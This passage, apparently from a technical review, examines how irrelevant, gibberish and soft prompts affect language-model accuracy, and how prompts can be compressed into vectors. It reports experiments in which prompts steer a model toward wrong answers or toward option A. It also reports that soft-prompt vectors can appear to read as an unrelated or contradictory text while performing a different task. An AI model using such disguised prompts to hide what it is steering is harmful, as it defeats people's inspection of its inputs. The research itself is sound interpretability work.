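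Webson and Pavlick concluded that models probably don't use instructions as people do, but they hadn't tested any people. In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) gave online workers similar items, each with two sentences and some text between them. When that text was a complaint about Middle English inflections, the workers still correctly answered whether the first sentence implied the second 79% of the time, compared with 75% for GPT-4 and 83% for T0++. Two related sentences and a choice between "yes" and "no" are apparently enough to suggest the task to both people and models.

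People and models differed more when the instruction was misleading. The workers followed it, while most of the models kept doing the inference task. GPT-4 behaved more like the workers, though inconsistently, so the 2021 result doesn't apply to all later models.

### A search for prompts about something else

Batorski and colleagues built a program that searches for the irrelevant system prompts that score best on a benchmark. Qwen3.5-27B first writes 24 prompts, instructed to avoid the benchmark's subject. A filter rejects any prompt that contains a forbidden word, such as "number" or "calculate" for maths. The program tests the rest on training questions and gives the best five back to Qwen3.5-27B, which mutates them into 24 new ones. After three rounds of mutation, the program chooses the winner using a separate set of questions.

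The best prompt for school maths on Qwen3.5-27B gives the model the role of an archivist who burns a scroll until one symbol survives. It tells the model to "keep your words minimal and heavy" and to end with "Final answer:" followed by the surviving symbol. With such prompts, the model solved 92.0% of the problems, compared with 83.1% when told to reason step by step.

Batorski and colleagues compared their prompts with seven general-purpose ones and with *PromptWizard* (Agarwal, Magazine and colleagues, 2025), a method designed to write readable prompts for a particular task. It has a language model repeatedly criticise and rewrite the instructions and worked examples. The table shows average accuracy over seven benchmarks.

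| Model | Best general prompt | PromptWizard | Unrelated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 43.84% | 39.61% | 42.74% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 37.91% | 34.12% | 37.70% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 49.40% | 58.13% | 57.77% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 60.07% | 67.99% | 73.24% |

The unrelated prompts scored highest with only one of the four models. With the two smallest, they scored about the same as the best general prompt, so the striking result comes mainly from Qwen3.5-27B.

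In a model's internal representations, the unrelated prompts were about as far from the task descriptions as random requests were, such as a request for a field note about a lighthouse lens. But neither this measure nor the word filter would reliably detect a metaphor for the task. The winning prompt for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, describes a sorter with four tiles, only one of which fits the empty slot. Most people would see that this resembles a multiple-choice question.

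The prompts transferred poorly between models and tasks. With prompts found for OLMo-3-7B on school maths, OLMo scored 89.7% on that subject, but Qwen3.5-0.8B scored only 37.8%, compared with 53.2% with prompts found for Qwen itself. With prompts found for OLMo on MedQA, a medical test, OLMo scored 14.2% on school maths and Qwen3.5-0.8B scored 0.1%. These last scores may be so low because MedQA is multiple-choice, and the prompts for such tests generally ask for just the letter of an option, which is never the answer to these maths problems.

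A single prompt can nevertheless work across all seven benchmarks. When the researchers searched for one, Qwen3.5-27B averaged 73.26%, the same as with a separate prompt for each benchmark. Anyone can understand this universal prompt, which has no archivist or tiles. It tells the model to remove all "conversational elements, context, and justification" and give only the result.

### Replacing the story with gibberish

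Batorski and colleagues tested whether the stories mattered by repeating the search on GPQA with prompts made mostly of invented fragments such as "q9&1!x". The table shows how often Qwen3.5-27B gave the result each search was designed to produce. Results for right answers are compared with the best general prompt, and results for the other two aims are compared with a direct order.

| Aim | Ordinary prompt | Readable unrelated prompt | Gibberish |
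|---|---|---|---|
| Give the right answer | 41.11% | 54.44% | 55.19% |
| Give a wrong answer | 71.10% | 72.22% | 63.33% |
| Choose option A | 92.20% | 99.73% | 56.67% |

The gibberish raised accuracy as much as the stories did but was much worse at making the model choose option A. A prompt can raise accuracy without supplying any answers, but to make a model choose A whatever the question, it has to contain something that singles out A. One of the readable prompts does this with a story about a cave in which only the first breath makes a visible cloud, and adds that the first option is "the only presence felt". The model had to use the meaning of such a text to choose A, so the prompt carried content as well as having an effect.

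The gibberish still produced the answer A more than twice as often as the 25% expected from guessing. Some of it may also have referred to A. One example that the researchers print contains "ltr#0" and "Emit ^0", and programmers usually count from zero, so "letter 0" would be A.

Batorski and colleagues go further than the evidence supports when they conclude that steering towards a specific output strictly requires a coherent story. They tried at most 96 candidates per run, all written by a language model, and the token-by-token searches described earlier have found nonsense that makes a model write a particular sentence.

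The results for wrong answers are hard to interpret, because random guessing among four options is wrong 75% of the time. A model could reach 72% by guessing, with no tendency to avoid the right answer. OpenBookQA, an easier science test, provides better evidence. Qwen3.5-27B normally gets about 95% of it right, but was wrong 81% of the time with unrelated prompts meant to mislead it. With a direct order to choose the most incorrect answer, it was wrong 92% of the time.

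The attempts to steer arithmetic answers need a similar baseline. Prompts meant to produce prime numbers yielded primes on 14% to 15% of the problems for all four models, which may be how often the correct answers are prime. When told directly to give a prime, Qwen3.5-27B did so 66% of the time.

### English inside the gibberish

The gibberish prompts carry some meaning. Their generator had to make at least 65% of the tokens gibberish but could include about 20 ordinary English words, plus a plain English rule about the final answer. It also had instructions to "subtly induce a disciplined response style". Batorski and colleagues' example of a prompt for raising accuracy includes the phrases "Pick the mark", "No extra text", "One char" and "Do not write more", and ends by asking for only the option letter.

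Together, these phrases form an instruction to answer with a single letter and no explanation, much like the universal prompt's instruction to give only a result. The fragments between them may contribute nothing. The researchers could have checked this by testing the English phrases alone, but they report no such test.

The GPQA test also seems to have been small. All the general prompts' scores for Qwen3.5-27B match whole numbers of right answers out of 90. That is about a fifth of the 448 questions in GPQA's main set, and the researchers say they held back a fifth of some benchmarks for testing. If the test did have 90 questions, the model got 37 right with the best general prompt, 49 with the readable unrelated prompts, and just under 50 on average with the gibberish. With PromptWizard it got between 44 and 45, only about five fewer than with the gibberish.

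With 90 questions, chance typically moves a score near 50% by about five points. The reported spread between runs is much smaller, at 0.64 points for the gibberish, but every run used the same questions, so the spread doesn't measure how much the score depends on which questions were chosen. The gap for option A is too large to be explained by this variation. The near-tie in accuracy between gibberish and stories is less informative, because the test could easily have missed a real difference of several points.

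### Whether shorter answers explain the gain

Batorski and colleagues limited every response to 256 tokens (very roughly 200 words). A model that reached the limit before stating its answer would presumably have got no credit. The general prompts mostly ask for some written reasoning, so the limit would lower their scores most, and would hardly affect a prompt that asks for one letter.

The scores fit this explanation fairly well. On school maths, Qwen3.5-27B scored lowest, at 47.3%, with a general prompt that asks it to recall similar problems before solving the one at hand. On OpenBookQA, where the questions need little reasoning, the unrelated prompts had no advantage. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, Batorski and colleagues measured 41.9% when they told the model to reason step by step and 67.1% with unrelated prompts. Qwen, the Alibaba team that developed the model,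 reports 86.1% on the same test. The model writes out its thinking by default, and Qwen's sample code allows up to 81,920 tokens. The unrelated prompts may therefore have recovered some of the points lost to the short token limit.

Brevity doesn't explain one result as easily. The winning prompt for MATH500, a set of competition problems, tells Qwen3.5-27B to describe the scratch of a quill and the smell of fresh ink. Following this instruction would have used up tokens on description, yet these prompts averaged 46% on MATH500, compared with 34% for the best general prompt. Perhaps the model ignored the instruction, or perhaps brevity is only part of the explanation.

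Test scores can also depend on where a model writes its answer. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on maths. Before training, one model answered a question about a runner's speed with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s". After training, it put the letter B in a formatted box. A scoring program that checks only the box marks the first answer wrong. On 500 science questions, such a program showed a gain of 30.6 points, but the gain was 9.8 points when Lyu rescored the same responses with a program that also accepts answers in the text. Across four pairs of models, this rescoring removed 82% of the reported gain on multiple-choice tests outside maths, but it removed almost none for one larger pair.

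Batorski and colleagues reduced this problem by adding the "Final answer:" requirement to the hand-written prompts they used for comparison. Rescoring their stored responses would show whether any of the problem remains. Rescoring could not recover answers that the models never reached, so the test would also need a much higher limit on response length.

### How much the search could write into a prompt

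Selection can put information about labelled answers into a prompt, as it can with the deletions that PromptQuine chooses. Batorski and colleagues don't estimate how much, so the limit below is the author's own calculation. There are 42,504 ways to keep 5 candidates out of 24, and the choice among them can convey at most

log₂ 42,504 ≈ 15.4 bits

per round, or about 46 bits over three rounds. If the generator saw the five in order of their scores, the order could add up to 6.9 bits each time. Picking one winner from all 96 candidates adds at most 6.6 bits.

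The prompts can't contain an answer key for 90 four-option questions, which would take 180 bits, and the search never saw the test questions. But 15.4 bits is plenty to encode a preference for short answers over long ones, or for option A, which takes only 2 bits to specify.

The limit applies only to information from the scores. The generator also had information about the kind of questions the model would face and could use it in a story without selection, so the four tiles with one empty slot could have appeared in the first batch.

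### Placeholder text and rows of slashes

Other researchers have also raised scores with text that contains no instructions about form. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that putting lorem ipsum, the pseudo-Latin that designers use as placeholder text, around the question improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 19.4% over its default prompt. The team compared the placeholder text with only a few other prompts, and the model is unusual. In *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), the same team trained it with randomly assigned rewards, and its score rose by 21.4 points, nearly as much as with correct rewards. Random rewards often failed to help Llama and OLMo models. A large gain on a Qwen model is therefore weak evidence about language models in general, and the best results for unrelated prompts also come from a Qwen model.

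Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, inserted a long row of slashes between the system prompt and the question. All six models they tested improved on MATH-500, but only by 0.3 to 2.6 points. Each slash receives very little of the network's attention, but together the slashes draw some attention away from the real words and shift the internal values in the first layer so that fewer are close to zero. When the researchers removed the slashes and directly pushed the near-zero values away from zero, scores rose by similar amounts. This suggests that the slashes helped by altering the network's computations rather than by conveying information.

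## Soft prompts trained for a task

A soft prompt is a short list of vectors, each a row of numbers as long as an embedding. It contains no tokens, unlike the prompts of Shi and colleagues, whose meaningless slashes are still ordinary tokens. A program adjusts the numbers in the vectors until a frozen model performs a particular task. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) proposed the simplest form of this training, which they called prompt tuning, in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*.

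### How prompt tuning works

Suppose the task is to label film reviews as positive or negative. The program turns each review into embeddings and puts a fixed number of extra vectors in front of them, using the same vectors for every review. It runs the frozen model on the whole sequence and reads off the probability of the right label. It then works backwards through the network to calculate how a small change to each number in the extra vectors would affect that probability, and moves each number slightly in the direction that raises the probability. Lester and colleagues repeated this 30,000 times, with 32 examples each time.

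Formally, the program looks for the vectors P that minimise

−Σ log Pr_θ(Y | [P; X])

X is the embedded input, Y is the right answer, [P; X] is the vectors P followed by the input, and θ is the frozen weights. The sum runs over the training examples. AutoPrompt optimizes much the same objective, but it can only replace whole tokens, whereas training can change P by any amount in any direction.

The number of trainable values in a soft prompt is the number of vectors times the length of an embedding. OPT-1.3b's embeddings have 2,048 numbers, so five vectors contain 10,240 values, which take up 163,840 bits at 16 bits each. Five ordinary tokens from the same model's vocabulary can carry at most 5 × log₂ 50,265, or about 78 bits. Training surely leaves most of the soft prompt's capacity unused, but it could still hold far more information than a phrase of the same length.

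Prompt tuning works best on large models. On the 11-billion-parameter version of T5, a Google model, prompt tuning with 100 vectors matched full fine-tuning on SuperGLUE, a set of eight difficult language tasks. On smaller versions, it did worse than fine-tuning. The largest version did well even with a single vector.

### The nearest words

The obvious way to read a soft prompt is to replace each vector with the token whose embedding is closest. Lester and colleagues listed the five closest tokens for each vector and found tight clusters of related words, such as "entirely", "completely", "totally", "altogether" and "100%". Random vectors from the same space had no such clusters. The words made no sense when read in order, but some were related to the task. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, "science", "technology" and "engineering" came up often, and about a fifth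 of the questions concern nature or science. They suggest that the vectors may prepare the model for a certain subject.

Lester and colleagues also found the names of a task's possible answers among the nearest words. This means little when training began from the embeddings of those names, but the names also appeared when training began from random numbers, so in those cases training must have put them there.

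More often, the nearest word seems to reflect where training started. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, checked soft prompts for six models and found that the starting token was still the nearest one for 84% to 100% of the vectors. But in five of the models, the vectors had moved far from that token, with a median cosine similarity to it between 0.25 and 0.34 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). In a space with thousands of dimensions, a vector can move far from one token without coming close to any other.

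Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed how misleading the nearest words can be by choosing them in advance. They trained vectors to solve one task while keeping them close to the embeddings of an unrelated text. To do this, they added a second term to the loss:

task loss(P) + γ × ‖P − E‖² / L

E is the embeddings of the chosen text, L is its length in tokens, and ‖P − E‖² is the squared distance between the vectors and those embeddings. γ sets how strongly training pulls the vectors toward the embeddings. When γ is zero, the formula is ordinary prompt tuning, and a very large γ would keep the vectors at the embeddings. Khashabi and colleagues found that 0.01 was a good compromise.

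The experiment used 62 texts: 32 instructions for other tasks and 30 random sentences from a large text collection. The model was GPT-2 Large, and training started from the embeddings of the chosen text. The table gives averages over all the texts. Its last column measures how many words the nearest-word reading shares with the chosen text.

| Task | Accuracy with free vectors | Accuracy with vectors held near an unrelated text | Word overlap with that text |
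|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two verdicts | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| Film reviews, five levels | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subjective or objective | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Type of answer a question needs | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

Holding the vectors near a chosen text lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points. In one case, the nearest words formed a line of C++ code for keeping a number within a range, and the vectors sorted film reviews into five levels of sentiment with 50.5% accuracy. The vectors worked equally well when the text was an instruction that contradicted the task, such as one to reverse the sentiment of a review. Holding them near a correct description of the task was no better, and the relative loss of accuracy averaged about 1.5% either way.

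This is possible because all the vectors in a whole region of the space have the same nearest token, so they are all read as the same word. The network still treats them differently, since its many layers can magnify a small difference in the input. With very short texts of only four vectors, the researchers could not both match the text closely and keep the accuracy. It was easier with larger models. When the task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative, the relative loss of accuracy was 1.2% with the smallest GPT-2 and 0.2% with the largest.

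The experiment by Khashabi and colleagues shows that the words nearest to a soft prompt's vectors are not a reliable guide to what the prompt does. But the vectors do relate to the task, because the model performs it almost as well with them as with unconstrained vectors. Whatever the model gets from them lies in their small displacements from the token embeddings, which rounding to the nearest word removes. The paper's conclusion that soft prompts "don't relate to the task being solved" therefore goes too far.

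In a few of the printed examples where the wording changed, the new words relate to the task. In a prompt trained to rate film reviews, "passive sheep" became "terrible sheep", and "terrible" is one of the five ratings. In a prompt for news topics, "down the" became "Messi in".

### Letting the model finish the description

In *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024) tried to get a description of the whole soft prompt instead of a word for each vector. Their method, InSPEcT, uses a second prompt that lists a few unrelated tasks, such as "Identify the type of this email: spam or not spam". The list ends with a row of x's, one for each vector in the soft prompt.

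The program first runs the model on the soft prompt and copies the internal state at each vector from one layer. It then runs the model on the list, overwrites the states at the x's with the copies at a chosen layer, and lets the model continue writing. If the copied states work as a description of a task, the model should put that description into words to match the rest of the list.

The researchers trained soft prompts for the five tasks in the table above, using two Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The description produced from a soft prompt for news topics was "Sports? Technology? Business? World?", which names all four topics. The best descriptions included every possible answer and scored 0.8 to 0.9 out of 1 for word overlap with a reference description. Descriptions also tended to improve as the soft prompt became more accurate during training. This is good evidence that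 they reflect something the soft prompt gained from training, because a model merely guessing common tasks would guess equally well throughout.

InSPEcT failed on the questions about answer types, where accuracy and descriptions were both poor. Ramati and colleagues left that task out of their results. Other descriptions were unclear, particularly early in training. One description for the five-level film reviews was "anarchy Is this a good or bad thing?"

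Many descriptions for that task listed only "good", "bad" and "neutral". Ramati and colleagues suggest that the soft prompts had not captured the full range of ratings, which would explain their accuracy of 50% to 60%. But with the same soft prompts, the model labelled 43.1% of the "terrible" reviews "terrible", a rating missing from those descriptions. A description can therefore omit a rating that the model still produces when given the soft prompt and a review.

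InSPEcT can also reveal how a soft prompt gets its answers. The SNLI dataset, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, has accidental regularities. For example, the word "outside" is associated with the answer that the second sentence follows from the first. The researchers trained ten soft prompts on SNLI and changed the second prompt to ask which features the task uses. Words like "outside" turned up more often than with untrained vectors. When one of these words appeared in the output, the model tended to give the associated answer too often.

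Later tests were less favourable. Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, report that InSPEcT depends heavily on which layer it takes states from and which layer it inserts them into. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 32 layers and so 1,024 possible pairs, most of which produce nonsense. The search for a good pair compares each output with the correct description, so the method looks better than it would if the user didn't already know what the soft prompt does. When Kongsomjit and colleagues chose a pair on one group of classification tasks and tried it on others, InSPEcT recovered none of the answer labels.

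Researchers trained a copy of a language model to translate the model's soft prompts into text, using thousands of soft prompts whose tasks they knew. On new classification tasks, the translator recovered 80% of the labels on average. For a task about drums, pianos, violins, flutes and guitars, it listed all five and added a harp, a cello and a banjo.

A second translator, trained on a wider range of tasks, wrote full instructions. When the original model was given these as prompts, its answers had a word overlap of 0.22 with the correct ones, compared with about 0.70 for the soft prompts. The translator probably didn't cause most of that gap, because the human-written instructions scored only about 0.2 on the training tasks. Each soft prompt had learned how the answers should look from 450 examples, and written instructions often leave that out.

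The second translator also made a serious mistake, in English so fluent that a reader could not tell from the wording that anything was wrong. It described the five-level film review task as sorting messages into invitations, requests to retweet and information.

### Training for readability

Another approach is to make the prompt readable during training. In *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025) require that the words nearest to the vectors represent them faithfully and that people can understand those words. They measured understandability by perplexity under GPT-2 XL.

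Patel and colleagues began with PEZ, a method that keeps adjustable vectors but rounds them to the nearest tokens at every step before measuring the loss. On BoolQ, the smallest version of T5 answered 38% of the questions correctly with PEZ prompts, the same as with no prompt, so they gave up on the method. With ordinary soft prompts, the model answered 62% correctly.

The model may have scored 62% by always answering "yes" when given a soft prompt, without any skill at answering the questions. The two figures add up to 100%, as they would if it also always answered "no" without a prompt. The words nearest to several of the soft prompts fit this explanation, since they are mostly Romanian but include "yes" repeatedly. If so, these vectors only steered the model toward answering "yes".

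The researchers measured the trade-off with RLPrompt, which searches for prompts made of real tokens and so meets the first requirement automatically. When they rewarded low perplexity as well as accuracy, accuracy at classifying film reviews as positive or negative fell from 81% to 71% with five-token prompts and from 78% to 69% with fifteen-token prompts.

The prompts lost accuracy but became only slightly more readable. A typical five-token prompt changed from "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly" to "Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely". At fifteen tokens, the search produced prompts that repeated "Site" and "Manager" over and over, because repetition is easy to predict. When the task was to rewrite reviews in another style, the score for preserving content fell by only about 10% and individual words became easier to recognise, but the prompts still weren't sentences.

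These results show that lowering perplexity reduces performance, but low perplexity is not the same as readability. The results also concern strings of tokens rather than vectors, despite the paper's title. It is still unknown whether vectors can be both readable and effective, although the experiment by Khashabi and colleagues suggests that it is easy to make vectors look readable without the words accurately describing what the vectors do.

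### Asking the model what its vectors mean

The vectors enter the model where words do, so the model might be able to explain them. In *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Apple tested this with Qwen3-VL-8B, which takes images and text. They trained one to three vectors to help it find objects in specialised pictures, such as aerial photographs, using ten labelled images per subject. The average score for locating objects rose from 10.8 to 14.2 out of 100.

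When the researchers asked the model directly what the vectors meant, it treated them as the nearest ordinary token, usually the space character that training had started from. Including the picture and the usual query didn't help either, because the vectors then made the model start locating objects.

The researchers therefore had the model describe the objects in each training picture while the vectors were active. They condensed the descriptions into a written prompt, which scored 12.5 when used without the vectors. The same procedure with no vectors at any stage scored 12.2, so the vectors contributed 0.3 points. They helped on ten of the twenty subjects and hurt on the other ten, which is what chance would produce. The larger gains were on aerial pictures and documents.

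In a separate test, the researchers removed the object's name from the query, so that the vectors had to supply the missing information. The small pieces of images nearest to the trained vectors then showed the object, which they did not when the query included the name. This suggests that training puts a specific concept into the vectors when the rest of the input lacks it.

A simpler experiment with arithmetic gave the clearest descriptions. The researchers trained ten vectors to make a 2-billion-parameter model add the numbers that followed, and other sets of ten to make it multiply them. They gave the model no written instruction about which operation to use. It solved 86% to 100% of new problems, depending on the operation and the size of the numbers.

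When the researchers asked the model about the vectors alone, it produced incoherent text, including some Hebrew and Greek. The nearest token didn't reveal the task either, because all 40 vectors across the four versions were closest to the same rare musical symbol. But when the researchers put the numbers 53 and 93 after the addition vectors and asked what the task was, the model wrote "What is the sum of the two numbers: 53 and 93?" With the multiplication vectors, it wrote "Multiply 53 by 93." The numbers were the same, so the operation must have come from the vectors.

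That counts as content, though only a small amount, and the researchers don't give success rates for the descriptions. Vectors that merely make the model inclined to multiply might also make it write the word "multiply", so it is hard to tell whether the model is reporting the task or starting to do it. Sometimes its description doesn't match what it does. With the vectors for adding one-digit numbers, the model gave 96% correct answers but often described the task as continuing a sequence.

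### An instruction or a small piece of fine-tuning

Lester and colleagues point out that prompt tuning leaves the network's function fixed and changes only its input, as an instruction does. They also found that soft prompts could generalise better than fine-tuning. After training on questions about Wikipedia passages, the soft prompt scored 66.8 on questions about textbooks, compared with 54.3 for the fine-tuned model. On five other sets of questions, the difference was less than two points either way. A soft prompt might generalise because it describes the task, but it also has far fewer numbers to adjust, which would keep it from memorising details of the training set.

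An instruction in English usually works on more than one model, but the soft prompts for locating objects lost most of their value when the researchers moved them from Qwen3-VL-8B to the newer Qwen3.5-9B. On the newer model, they raised the average score from 9.9 to 10.7, and scores fell on seven of the twenty subjects. Some of the information in the prompts was evidently useful to both models, but much of the benefit depended on the original one.

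Stronger evidence for the fine-tuning view comes from untrained networks. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) found that soft prompts can work well even on these networks, by changing the internal activity in ways that real tokens cannot. An untrained network has learned no language, so the vectors can't be working as instructions. By contrast, Kervadec and colleagues' search for token strings almost always failed on an untrained network.

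Soft prompts can also reproduce much of the improvement from long training. Zhang and colleagues took 23 pairs of models, each a model before and after reinforcement learning on maths, programming or multi-step computer tasks. For each pair, they trained 256 vectors for the earlier model on correct answers written by the later one. In 22 of the pairs, the vectors recovered at least 90% of the improvement. One earlier model's success rate at fixing real software bugs rose from 24.90% to 45.65%, slightly above the later model's 44.05%. The researchers chose some of the reported versions by their scores on the test questions, which would inflate the results a little.

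In one maths model, the vectors made "But", "Check" and question marks more likely, and "So" and "Thus" less likely. The model began to check its intermediate results instead of moving on. The vectors closed 86.8% of the gap between its next-token probabilities and those of the later model, while written instructions to check and verify the work closed at most 2.1%.

The vectors had most of their effect while the model wrote its answer, rather than while it read the question. When the model could use them only while writing the answer, 80% of the improvement remained, compared with 33% when it could use them only while reading the input. The researchers conclude that a soft prompt "does not learn a message that can be put into words".

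The comparison does not fully support this conclusion. The gap includes habits of phrasing, such as how often a sentence starts with "But", which an instruction like "check your work" is unlikely to reproduce. A written prompt might bring the same gain in correct answers while closing little of the gap. Zhang and colleagues also tried only instructions that people had thought of. A fairer comparison would search for the best readable instruction, scoring candidates in the same way as the vectors.

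One could also test whether the vectors still work inside a new sentence. People can limit or reverse a written instruction, for example by asking a model to apply it only to the second of two reviews, and the same could be tried with the vectors. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) describes a suitable set-up, which adds new words to a frozen model's vocabulary and trains only their embeddings, so that each word comes to stand for a concept.

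The arithmetic experiment comes closest to such a test. When the researchers put the multiplication vectors into differently worded requests, the model still treated the task as multiplication but often got the product wrong, giving 4,949 or 4,989 for 53 × 93 instead of 4,929. The vectors acted like an instruction in that the choice of operation carried over to new wording, but the model's accuracy depended on the format used in training, as it would after narrow fine-tuning.

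## Documents and instructions packed into a few vectors

A program computes compressed vectors from a particular text, such as an instruction or a news article, and a model receives them in place of that text. It is easier to tell what is missing from these vectors than from a soft prompt trained for a task, which has no original text to compare it with. Researchers can have the model write out the original, ask it questions about the text, or check whether it behaves as it would with the original in its prompt. These tests can give very different results for the same vectors.

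### Gist tokens

In *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens*, Mu, Li and Goodman (2023) compressed instructions by limiting which earlier tokens a model can use. A language model normally draws on all earlier tokens when processing a new one, through a mechanism called attention. An attention mask blocks access to some of them.

Suppose the input is the instruction "Translate to French", then an extra gist token, then "The cat". The mask stops "The cat" and the answer from drawing directly on the instruction. They can draw on the gist token, which can draw on the instruction, so the instruction can affect the answer only through the network's internal state at the gist token. Mu and colleagues fine-tuned models with this mask on about 130,000 examples, and the models learned to store instructions at that position and use them.

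After training, a program can run the model once on a new instruction, save the state at the gist token, and discard the instruction. In LLaMA-7B, an early Meta model, this state has two lists of 4,096 numbers for each of the model's 32 layers. One gist token therefore stores 262,144 numbers, 64 times as many as a single token's embedding.

The hardest test used 252 human-written instructions that averaged about 26 tokens. ChatGPT compared the answers with those of a model trained without the mask, so a win rate of 50% would mean equal quality. LLaMA-7B won 45.8% of the time with one gist token, 24.6% with one keyword from the instruction, and 22.2% with no instruction. The gist token evidently carries much more information about the instruction than its topic.

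Matching the wording was harder. The two models gave identical answers almost half the time for instructions used in training, but only about 10% of the time for the human-written ones. Different wording is sometimes worse. In one case, the gist token preserved the task and the subject but not the exact label. The instruction asked for a news category from a list that included "Arts & Culture", and FLAN-T5-XXL, the other model in the study, answered "Culture".

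### The in-context autoencoder

Mu and colleagues changed the weights of the model that reads the gist tokens. Ge, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Autoencoder for Context Compression in a Large Language Model*, kept the reader frozen and trained a separate encoder, a lightly modified copy of the same model. The encoder takes in up to 512 tokens of text followed by 128 extra positions, and its outputs at those positions are 128 vectors called memory slots. The frozen model receives the slots and a marker that signals it to write out the text. Training adjusts the encoder to maximise

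log P(c | m₁, …, m₁₂₈)

where c is the original text and m₁ to m₁₂₈ are the slots. The encoder also trains on continuing the text past its end, and later on answering requests about it.

With ordinary text of 512 tokens, the restored version scored 99.3 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlap in word sequences. With random tokens it scored 0.2. Ge and colleagues also replaced each token in ordinary text with the next one in the vocabulary list, which scored 3.5. Anyone with the list could reverse that replacement, so the altered text holds as much Shannon information as the original, but the encoder had never learned to handle such text.

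Lack of space can't explain the failure. At 16 bits per number, 128 slots of 4,096 numbers hold about 8.4 million bits, while 512 random tokens from this model's 32,000-token vocabulary need only about 7,700 bits.

Ge and colleagues compare the restoration errors to human slips of memory, such as writing "large pretrained models" for "large pretrained language models". Their example also contains a worse error, which loses the finding. In the original, in-context learning "behaves similarly to explicit finetuning at the prediction level", but in the restored version it "behaves like us to the same extent". One garbled sentence barely lowers an overlap score, even if it is the most important sentence.

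Answers to requests about the text were worse than one would expect from the restoration scores. GPT-4 compared answers that Llama-2-7b-chat gave from 128 slots with those it gave from the original text. It preferred the answers from the slots 19.6% of the time and those from the original text 45.4% of the time, and rated the rest as ties. With 256 slots, half the length of the text, it preferred each about equally often.

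### How much one vector can hold

A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each holds 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of about 128,000 takes log₂ 128,000, or about 17 bits. One vector could therefore specify at most about 3,860 tokens chosen at random.

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured how much of this space a frozen model can use. They started with a random vector for each text and, without an encoder, adjusted its numbers for up to 5,000 steps, much as in prompt tuning, until the model reproduced the text. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B with one vector.

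| Kind of text | Longest text recovered | Information supplied by the vector |
|---|---|---|
| Old books | 1,568 tokens | 4,866 bits |
| Fan fiction published after the model's release | 1,568 tokens | 4,769 bits |
| Random words | 792 tokens | 4,541 bits |

A text counted as recovered if the model predicted over 99% of its tokens correctly. The model was given the true preceding tokens at each step, so a mistake did not affect later predictions. The information supplied is the drop in the model's uncertainty about the text, as with usable information.

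The model did as well on the new fan fiction, which it can't have memorised, as on the old books. The number of bits is also nearly the same for all three kinds of text. The limit therefore seems to depend on how unpredictable a text is, not how long it is. The vector has to supply only what the model can't predict by itself, which is much less for a novel than for a list of random words of the same length.

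The 4,866 bits are only 7.4% of the 65,536 available. One reason is that the frozen network can't turn every pattern of numbers into a different text. Kuratov and colleagues trained several vectors for the same text and found them scattered, often no more alike than vectors for different texts. The model made errors when given vectors on the straight line between two working ones. Many patterns therefore produce the same text as others or don't work, which leaves fewer to represent other texts.

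The vector reduces the number of positions the model has to process, but it doesn't save disk space. It takes up 8,192 bytes, while 1,568 tokens of English take up roughly 6,300 at four characters per token. Finding the vector can take 10 to 20 minutes for a long text on a larger model, so the experiment shows how much a vector can hold but doesn't show how much an encoder could put there in a single pass.

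### Reciting a prompt and following it

A vector that makes a model recite a system prompt may not make it follow that prompt. Dong, Jia and colleagues (2026) trained single vectors to replace system prompts for frozen models in *Learning a Single Token to Replace Long System Prompts in LLMs*. The maths prompt had about 1,584 tokens, mostly worked examples, and the role-playing prompts averaged about 337.

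Their method combines recitation and imitation. For recitation, they first train a separate marker that makes the model repeat whatever precedes it. For imitation, the model answers practice questions with the full prompt, and training adjusts the vector until the model gives nearly the same next-token probabilities with the vector instead. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. The role-play score is how often GPT-4o preferred the model's answer to a reference answer from GPT-4.

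| Input before the question | School maths | Role-play |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.67% | 60.37% |
| Full system prompt | 81.98% | 69.29% |
| One vector trained only to recite the prompt | 2.46% | 21.41% |
| One vector trained only to imitate its effects | 76.64% | 55.12% |
| One vector trained for both | 81.71% | 66.17% |

The vector trained only for recitation was far worse than no prompt. Dong and colleagues suggest that such a vector combines the prompt's content with an implicit order to recite it, so they moved the order into a separate marker. But a vector trained to recite with that marker, without imitation, still scored only 2.45% on maths. Separating the order from the content helped only when training had a second objective, either imitating the full prompt's effects or producing reference answers.

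Dong and colleagues report that their vectors keep 98.9% of the full prompt's performance on average. This overstates the result, because Llama-3.1-8B gets about 90% of its full-prompt maths score with no prompt. The vector kept 97% of the prompt's improvement on maths and 65% on role-play. It succeeded more clearly with Qwen3-4B, whose role-play score rose from 38.75% to 94.50% with the full prompt and to 92.87% with the vector.

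Matching behaviour on one kind of question doesn't show that the vector retains the rest of the prompt. Suppose a system prompt includes a phone number that none of the practice questions ask about. Imitation would not train the vector to keep the number. Only the recitation objective, which has a tenth of the weight in training, would do that.

### Answering questions from compressed passages

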